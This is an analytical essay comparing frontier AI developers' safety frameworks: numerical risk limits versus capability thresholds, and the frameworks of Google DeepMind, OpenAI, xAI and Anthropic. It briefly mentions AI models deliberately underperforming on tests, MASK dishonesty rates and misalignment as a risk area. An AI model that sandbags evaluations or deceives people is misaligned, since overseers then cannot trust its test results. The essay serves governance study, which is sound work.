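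Another weakness of the fictional limit is that it treats all damage above $500 million alike. A 0.9% chance of losing $600 million and a 0.9% chance of losing $60 billion would both be acceptable. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators more often set several pairs of probability and severity, at least for deaths, so they can require larger disasters to be less likely.

The limit is also only a ceiling, so it does not require a developer whose estimated risk is 0.9% to reduce that risk further. Adding a lower target, or a rule like ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") for risks below the ceiling, would fix this.

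Campos and colleagues admit that researchers don't yet understand in detail how AI could cause these harms, and that current techniques can't rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk below a given limit. This is the method's largest weakness, because it works only if someone can estimate the steps well enough.

### How much of this developers had adopted

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies that twelve companies had published as promised at Seoul. The assessment first appeared in December 2025, and the scores below come from a revised 2026 version.

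The assessment has 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. On each criterion, a company could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers ignored other documents, such as reports on individual models, so a company with good private practices and a vague policy would score badly.

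Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was smallest for risk analysis, which includes setting a limit. There the median was 17% and the combined score was 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for risk analysis may not exist yet, whereas developers could borrow governance practices from banks or airlines.

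All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, and only Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) stood out. None of the twelve stated what probability of a given level of harm it would accept. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Meta listed the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

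The assessment is not independent of the proposal. All six of its authors did the work at SaferAI, three of them also wrote the framework by Campos and colleagues, and its criteria come from that framework. So a developer that deliberately chooses capability thresholds over numerical limits will lose marks for it. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The authors disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

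This connection makes the overall ranking a poor guide to which company is safest. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which rates more than published policies, gave them 5% and 20%. The finding about risk tolerance is more reliable, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability. Even G42, which had SaferAI's help, was not among the three companies that stood out on this criterion.

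The findings are also a snapshot. Anthropic replaced the version that earned its 34% in February 2026.

### A limit that informs decisions without making them

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI agree that in theory a limit on risk is the best test of whether a model needs more safeguards. They object to making it the decision rule now because there is little data on past AI incidents, so analysts have to rely on risk models and expert judgement. The knowledge needed is also split between companies, which know most about what their systems can do, and governments, which know most about who might want to misuse them. An error in any estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model or hold back a useful one.

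They recommend that a developer set a limit on risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly by testing models against those thresholds. Capability tests are much less uncertain than estimates of deaths or damage. The limit would ensure that someone had at least asked how much risk each threshold implies.

A numerical limit on risk could loosen some thresholds as well as tighten others. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely that is. If few people have both the means and the wish to use a dangerous capability, a threshold based on possibility alone may be too strict.

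A developer can also compare its estimated risk directly with the limit before a release. Exceeding the limit could require the developer to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to run more tests with outside evaluators. It would not automatically stop the release.

Koessler and colleagues differ most clearly from Campos and colleagues when an estimate exceeds the limit and the safeguards can't be improved in time. Campos and colleagues would pause development, while Koessler and colleagues would let the company keep a capability threshold that appears too permissive if the model's benefits are substantial or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. But a company under commercial pressure is likely to claim that it distrusts the estimate. Treating the limit as one consideration among many therefore makes it a much weaker defence against motivated reasoning,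 unless the company has to explain the exception to someone who can refuse it.

But a binding limit gives the people who produce the estimates a reason to make them low. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, so that one group estimates how much a model helps with acquiring a biological agent and another how much it helps with releasing it. No assessor would then know whether the final figure was above the limit. Regulators could also check the estimates or require outsiders to take part.

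Later work is divided on whether a policy needs a numerical limit. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) don't make such a limit a condition of a good policy. They ask whether there are clear causal pathways by which the policy would keep risk acceptable. In 2025 Campos and colleagues argued for a binding limit. Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned the same year that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful developer if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

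Some developers respond to this problem by assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. But they warn that if each developer's baseline includes the models it expects from its rivals, all of them can justify recklessness by pointing to one another.

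For decisions about individual releases, the intermediate view is currently easier to defend than a binding limit. But it still requires developers to state what probability of a given amount of harm they will accept, which none of the twelve companies had done.

### Who may choose the limit

One objection is that a private company has no standing to decide how much risk society should accept, particularly when it would receive much of the profit and other people would suffer most of the harm. Those who favour numerical limits largely agree. Campos and colleagues say regulators should set the limits through democratically legitimate processes, and Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to do this. In the four industries Behrens and Özcan studied, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, and companies have to show that they meet the standard.

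Advocates of a stated limit reply that a developer without one still chooses a limit, because releasing a model means accepting whatever risk remains after its safeguards. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that may be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. If the company never calculates or publishes a figure, it has still made the decision for everyone, and outsiders have little basis for challenging it.

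This reply is a persuasive argument for disclosure, but it doesn't make the company's choice legitimate. If a company publishes a limit of 1%, a legislator can argue for 0.1%. Publishing the limit could also make 1% seem like an accepted standard, even though no one outside the company has agreed to it.

Copying another industry's number wouldn't settle what the limit should be. Many regulators use the same figure, one in a million, for an individual's annual risk of death. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A developer free to choose its precedent could therefore make its limit up to 100,000 times looser.

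Regulators can instead weigh an activity's risks against its benefits. The maritime industry has done this using aviation's ratio of benefit to risk, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

In practice, companies also can't set the limit alone, because the public bears the combined risk from all of them. If five developers each accept a 1% annual chance of the same kind of disaster, and the risks are independent, the public faces an annual chance of about 4.9% of at least one. Each company can stay within its own limit while the total exceeds what the public would have chosen. Only a body with authority over all five could limit the total and divide it among them. Even a national regulator would be deciding partly for people abroad, since someone can use a model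 to cause harm in any country.

Until such a body exists, a company could publish its limit as a proposal. The nuclear industry offers a precedent. The NRC's history of its safety goals includes early proposals from the Atomic Industrial Forum, the Electric Power Research Institute and the General Atomic Company, as well as from the NRC's own advisers, though the regulator still made the decision. Campos and colleagues similarly ask developers to consult the public, seek guidance from regulators and justify any significant departure from other industries' norms. Stelling and colleagues gave nearly every company a score of 0% for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance.

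Developers may have a legal reason to avoid precise numbers. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to keep a risk below 1% a year gives regulators a specific claim to test, which a competitor's promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk does not. Requiring every large developer to state a limit would remove the advantage of being vague.

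## The case for capability thresholds and case-by-case judgement

Developers don't promise to keep a risk below 1% a year, partly because they fear fines and partly because, they argue, nobody could tell whether they were keeping the promise. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice make a known toxin, but no test gives the probability that someone will kill thousands of people with the model's help. Most developers therefore promise to test for dangerous capabilities, add safeguards when a model has them, and have senior staff judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

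### Why developers test capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) makes this argument most fully. The forum's members include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, so this is the developers' own case. Nuclear engineers can often estimate the chance of an accident from component failure records, but AI developers have no such records. They must also guard against deliberate misuse, whereas aviation engineers mostly guard against unintended failures. Attackers will look for ways around new safeguards, so even a good record of past attacks could mislead.

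The forum describes two kinds of threshold that developers apply in order. An enabling capability threshold is an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. Once a model has that ability, the developer applies an acceptable deployment threshold, which is a set of criteria for deciding whether the safeguards make the model safe enough to release or train further. This "if-then" structure lets developers avoid spending resources on safeguards against abilities that no model has yet, while knowing in advance what will require them to act.

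For biological weapons, for example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes capability tests that cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get past the refusals, and they give it the best tools available. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and decides beforehand what scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can ask for expert testing or laboratory studies. It treats any result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

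These tests give fairly direct evidence of what a model can do, but not of how often people will misuse it or how much harm they will cause. Developers who use capability thresholds can therefore wait to estimate the probability of harm until a model is dangerous enough for the estimate to matter.

The emphasis on testing also affects which dangers have a threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is measurable, as well as plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It puts several other capabilities in "research categories", including a model's ability to carry out long tasks without direction and its ability to deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI promises to study these and lists possible responses, but it hasn't defined High and Critical levels for them as it has for the capabilities it tracks.

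### Google DeepMind's five steps

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the vocabulary of enterprise risk management. Google published this version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026, and it was still the latest listed on Google DeepMind's website in late July.

Google starts by identifying areas in which its models could contribute to severe harm. It lists four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research combined with misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). It writes scenarios for each area and works out the minimum abilities a model would need to make them possible, which it calls critical capability levels. Version 3.1 of its framework added tracked capability levels, lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe.

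The next step is inherent risk assessment, in which Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release. It tests later versions if they have gained abilities that might undermine the case for accepting the risk. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical capability levels, so that a model is less likely to cross a critical level between assessments. The assessment mainly establishes whether the model has reached one of these levels, rather than producing the expected loss an accountant would look for. If the model hasn't reached the level, Google considers the risk acceptable.

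If the model has reached a level, Google turns to security and deployment measures. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft. For the critical levels on misuse, Google recommends "security level 2+", which is the second level of a scale developed by RAND, an American research organisation, plus defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI progress, and level 4 for models that could replace, at a similar cost, any Google team working on AI capabilities. Deployment measures, such as monitoring accounts and training the model to refuse dangerous requests, make misuse harder once people have access.

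Google then assesses residual risk by trying to break its own safeguards and studying how attackers might respond. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case.

The last step before an external release is for "the appropriate governance function" to decide that the residual risk is acceptable. For misuse risks, Google can use a model internally or train it further without this judgement on deployment safeguards, but it still has to consider the security of the weights.

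*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) writing in a personal capacity, welcomes the tracked levels, the stronger security and the clearer process. But it criticises Google for not identifying who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google also promises to involve outside experts only "as needed", without specifying when they would take part or what information they would receive. These gaps matter more for Google than for a company with a numerical limit, because Google's decisions depend more on the judgement of whoever makes them.

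### What takes the place of a target

Google has no target or numerical ceiling for residual risk. When its reviewers decide whether to release a model that people could misuse, they ask whether the safeguards have reduced the risk to an "acceptable level". Google DeepMind lists four considerations that can inform the answer.

- *How well the safeguards work.* Tests might show that attackers are unlikely to get past the model's refusals.
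- *How widely Google will release the model.* A small private trial may pose much less risk than a public launch.
- *What other public models offer.* If a competitor's model is equally capable and easier to misuse, Google's adds less risk.
- *What has happened before.* Frequent attempts at misuse would call for stronger safeguards, and rare ones for weaker.

All of these are relevant to the risk, but Google doesn't explain how to combine them or what result would be unacceptable. Past incidents are also a poor guide when a capability is new, because the first model to reach a critical level has no history of misuse at that level. A reviewer could easily mistake that lack of history for evidence of safety.

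The GovAI post also points out that Google's tracked and critical levels for weapons of mass destruction differ only in whether the resulting harm would be "significant" or "severe", and that Google doesn't explain the difference. A reviewer therefore has no stated probability to compare the risk with, and only a loose idea of the severity.

Google adds that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Unlike the ALARP rule ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which British nuclear operators balance safety against cost, Google's principle doesn't tilt the balance towards safety. For instance, Google rejects higher security for models that assist cyberattacks. It argues that defenders could adapt if someone stole one, so the extra security probably wouldn't justify the harm to innovation.

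An acceptable level also sets a maximum for risk but no target below it. Google may well keep reducing a model's risk after its reviewers have accepted it, but the acceptance test doesn't require further reductions.

### How a competitor can loosen the standard

Google defines its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI, so a competitor's release can't change whether a Google model has reached one. But Google's reviewers can take competitors into account when they decide what risk to accept, so another company's release can affect that decision.

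Suppose that in January, reviewers at a developer with this policy estimate that releasing a model would raise the annual chance of a severe attack from 1% to 1.5%. They reject the release because they won't accept an increase of more than 0.2 percentage points. In June a competitor releases a similar model with weak safeguards, and the chance of an attack rises to 3%. Most attackers would now use the competitor's model, so releasing the first developer's model would raise the chance only to 3.1%, and the reviewers approve it in July. The model, its safeguards and the policy are the same as in January, but the public now faces a 3.1% annual chance of a severe attack, about twice the 1.5% that the reviewers refused to allow.

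Each decision is defensible. Refusing in July would have lowered the chance of an attack by only 0.1 percentage points, and the public would have lost whatever benefits the model offered. But no one decided that 3.1% was acceptable, and outsiders have no policy change to notice or challenge. The next developer can then start from 3.1%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and warns that an irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone.

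The standard doesn't tighten again so easily. If the competitor strengthened its safeguards in August, the first developer's model might become the easier one to misuse. Google DeepMind may update a risk assessment after release in response to monitoring, but it doesn't promise to repeat the comparison when competitors improve.

Google can apply the same reasoning to security, accepting protection below its recommended level if it is at least as strong as what other developers give similar models. Google argues that its recommendations will work only if the entire field adopts them, and it is right that strong security at one company does little good if someone can steal an equivalent model from another. But if every developer waits for the others, none will pay for better security.

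Some developers' capability thresholds can also move. According to the forum's June 2025 description of their policies, Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. Microsoft and Amazon also compared a model with what was already available. Under such a test, one company's reckless release could keep a later model from triggering extra safeguards.

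A company could avoid this and still take competitors into account by publishing, for each release, whether it would have accepted the risk if no comparable model existed. It could release the model even if the answer was no, but outsiders would see that the decision depended on another developer's weak safeguards.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings of its earlier policy, saying they played no practical part in the work. It kept two capability levels in each of three areas.

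| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and executes new attacks from a general instruction |
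| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Does AI research at a superhuman level, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI won't deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, its stated response to a Critical model is to halt further development.

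This is a firmer commitment than many numerical limits would be, because it applies without anyone estimating a probability. OpenAI has to stop even if its experts disagree about whether a model creates a 0.1% or a 5% chance of catastrophe. But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard itself.

For High models, the deployment decision depends on the meaning of "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI's staff list the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and match each one to safeguards. For each safeguard, they choose a measure of how well it works and a threshold it must meet, which together form a key control indicator. They then estimate the residual risk and write a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee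 oversees it.

OpenAI sets thresholds for its controls separately for each deployment and doesn't commit to any value beforehand. A filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests lets through 100 times as many as one that stops 99.9%, and the policy doesn't settle which would be sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, praises the new version's structure but argues that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

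### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI measures its High level in biology against the tools available in 2021, so that threshold, like Google's, doesn't change when a competitor releases a model. But OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

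The public announcement is a clear improvement on Google's approach, because under this clause the standard changes only if someone decides to change it. The promise to remain more protective than the competitor is weaker than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI requires safeguards that stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a competitor's stop 60%. OpenAI could meet this condition with safeguards that stop 65%, which would let through 35 times as many attempts as before. The Safety Advisory Group could prevent this only by finding that the change meaningfully increased the overall risk, which is harder to show the more harm the competitor's model already makes possible.

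Competitors can also affect the outcome through the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary test of whether safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about competitors' safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't attach the clause's conditions to this part of the test. The group could therefore find weaker safeguards sufficient because of a competitor's model, without OpenAI formally adjusting its requirements or announcing anything. OpenAI could close this gap by applying the same disclosure rule to the clause and the ordinary test.

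### OpenAI's rules in December 2026

OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Later that month it was still rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The update that OpenAI had expected to make in advance was therefore late, or nearly late.

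OpenAI changed its practices before it changed the document. It paused some training and strengthened its monitoring. The stronger monitoring required about 20% extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the new practices.

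By November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes training without live internet access and monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. However, Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, appears to have remained the published version in December 2026.

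This episode is evidence for both sides of the argument about flexibility. OpenAI could tighten its safeguards within weeks because it didn't have to wait for a new policy. But someone trying to hold the company to its rules in December had to combine an old framework with several blog posts. OpenAI had also described some of the newer practices as early guidelines that it expected to change.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework has sections on deciding which risks to accept and on risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

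The two documents seem to define serious harm very differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the newer Frontier Governance Framework covers single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 500 people would count under the first definition but not the second. The GovAI post describes such separate compliance documents as unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to publish one.

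### xAI's limits on benchmark scores

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose numbers for its acceptance criteria. Under its risk management framework of August 2025, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models make statements they don't believe when someone puts pressure on them.

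These criteria have advantages over an undefined "acceptable level". A result of 6% clearly fails a 5% limit, and a competitor's release doesn't alter the limit. However, the numbers refer to test results, and xAI would need a further argument to connect them to harm. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted queries and therefore passes. If each rewording of a question has an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has an 87% chance of getting an answer. That answer could be enough to help build a weapon, or it could be in a school textbook. The limit on dishonesty is even harder to interpret, since a model could pass while lying in 49% of the test cases.

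Campos and colleagues also want developers to set limits on test scores, but only after working out which scores would keep the probability of harm below a stated level. Without that step, a precise number can be as arbitrary as a vague phrase and is more likely to reassure people who don't know what the test measures.

### What the frameworks leave unstated

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000. The University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published the memo in October 2025. Three of its contributors work at SaferAI, which favours numerical limits, but many others come from standards bodies and research institutes.

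The main omission they found is the connection between thresholds and risk. Under the standards, an organisation should define how it measures likelihood and consequences, and then express its analysis in those terms. The AI developers rarely explained why they had chosen a threshold or what a test result implied about the likelihood of harm. It was also unclear whether levels in different areas represented similar amounts of risk. OpenAI's High levels in biology and cybersecurity share a name, but one could be far more dangerous than the other, so the labels would not help a manager who could fund only one set of safeguards decide which to choose.

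Ziosi and colleagues also found that most of the frameworks were ambiguous about resources or didn't address them, although risk management standards stress that an organisation must allocate enough to carry out its policy. Developers listed safeguards they might use but rarely explained how they planned to implement them. The researchers considered OpenAI a rare exception because it set out a process for choosing safeguards and judging whether they were sufficient.

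The memo covers Google's version 2.0, and version 3.1 now has explicit steps for inherent and residual risk. Google still doesn't state a budget or number of staff, though some of its security examples, such as dedicated insider-risk teams and 24-hour incident response, would clearly require both. OpenAI comes closer to discussing money in its section on self-improvement, where it writes that it will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, and significant progress on them by the time one reaches High. But it doesn't specify an amount, so either a small or a very large investment could count as "significant progress".

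The comparison favours the developers in some respects. Ziosi and colleagues note that general risk standards rarely include early indicators that trigger a deeper assessment, or independent testing of the kind some developers use. International standards also change slowly and were not written with frontier AI in mind. A developer that adopted ISO 31000 would still have to devise most of its own tests.

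### How much flexibility the developers' reasons justify

One reason for developers to keep their discretion is that they can't know which safeguards future models will need. Google DeepMind may choose specific measures only when a model reaches a capability level, so that it can consider the threats at that time. This is sensible, but it supports letting developers choose their methods, which a numerical limit on risk also allows.

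Another reason is that the same abilities can do good and harm. A model that helps design drugs may also help someone design a weapon, and strict safeguards could block legitimate researchers. Reviewers should consider this, but a company that earns money from those researchers isn't a neutral judge. If the company uses a model's benefits to justify a release, it should at least record which benefits it counted and how much extra risk it accepted for them.

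The best argument for case-by-case judgement is that risk estimates are uncertain. If experts' estimates of a risk differ by a factor of 100, a rule that follows their average could easily produce a bad decision. But a developer can state a target without accurate measurements, which it needs only to check whether it has met the target. Google could publish the level of risk its reviewers have in mind, which would at least let critics argue about it. It could also admit that it can measure this risk only roughly, and still let the reviewers decide each case.

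Competition is the one reason for case-by-case judgement that developers can't address alone. The Frontier Model Forum warns that, without industry-wide or international rules, a company may be unable to maintain a fixed standard. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed that every developer show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Common rules would keep a careful company from falling behind a careless one, so it would no longer loosen its standard each time a competitor took less care.

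The proposal depends on a measure that works across companies. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity measures general ability, so it is even less useful for estimating the probability of an attack than a test of hacking or biology. OpenAI doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the thresholds or what part governments would play.

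## The case for publishing safety goals instead of risk levels

Until governments or the industry agree on common rules, each developer has to decide what it can promise on its own. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its Claude models at an acceptable level. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a published list of planned safety work and a regular report on how much risk remains.

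### From acceptable levels to published goals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the earliest frontier AI safety framework. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI blog post, that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

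In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It didn't put a number on "acceptable", but the promise was about the level of risk, so Anthropic could in principle break it even if it finished every safety project on time.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the whole history of the policy.

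| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Drops tests fixed in advance in favour of a general case that a model is far enough from a threshold; extends the interval between full assessments from three months to six |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
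| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with a Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, request external reviews |
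| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; lets Anthropic restrict fully unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 staff |

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. One threshold covers AI that could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones and to advise governments on detecting such threats. Its tougher recommendation for the industry is that a developer make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security near level 4 on RAND's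 scale. It uses these industry recommendations as a "north star" for its own planning but won't commit to following them unilaterally.

### Why Anthropic gave up the old promise

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which no company can get a good result by acting alone. The public faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation hasn't arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

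The argument depends on how much a careful developer's research would reduce its competitors' risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three developers have independent annual chances of causing a catastrophe, 1% for the careful one and 3% for each of the others. The combined risk is about 6.9%, and it falls to 5.9% if the careful developer pauses. But suppose that by continuing, the careful developer would produce research that cut its competitors' risk to 2.5% each. The combined risk with all three at work would then also be about 5.9%, so a pause would not reduce it. If the research cut their risk further, a pause would make the public less safe.

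The careful developer could also make its competitors more dangerous. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses three ways Anthropic acknowledges it may speed up other companies. They can train models on Claude's outputs, adopt Anthropic's technical ideas, and see from its sales that a product is worth building. If this raised each competitor's risk from 3% to 3.5%, the combined risk would be 7.8%, and a pause that prevented the increase would be much more valuable. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on its estimate of its own influence, which nobody has measured.

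Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under version 2.2, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misalignment if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

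The replacement threshold has caused similar trouble. In version 3.0, it was AI that could "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". This could have meant doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1 Anthropic specified the rate. In an example Anthropic gave later, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. In version 3.4 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

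Anthropic declared this threshold met in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company explained that it had relied on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. If an automatic pause had depended on this threshold, Anthropic could have defended saying that it had been met or that it hadn't.

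Ambiguity matters more when crossing a threshold is expensive. Under the old policy, declaring a higher threshold reached could oblige Anthropic to build very costly safeguards or stop work, which gave the company a motive to conclude that it hadn't reached one. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also gave this as a reason for the rewrite, and they point to an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, for the company's detailed reasoning. The November declaration is some evidence that Anthropic now finds it easier to admit crossing a threshold, but not strong evidence, because a company preparing to sell shares to the public also has legal reasons to tell investors about such things.

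### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making sure that models behave as intended) and policy. It started with eight goals in February 2026. The archive *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) keeps the original wording of goals that Anthropic has since finished or changed.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Original date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
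|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic called it fulfilled on 8 July |
| Check that Claude's training follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
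| Find ways past the safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

The two goals that Anthropic reported meeting in April were modest, and it had been "highly confident" of meeting both. One was a report on data retention, which mattered because Anthropic keeps no data from some customers under its agreements with them, and this makes misuse harder to detect. The other only required staff to choose security projects and start them. They chose a small-scale mock-up of research under extreme security, and a method for proving that an answer came from a particular set of model weights, which would help reveal whether an attacker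 had secretly altered a model.

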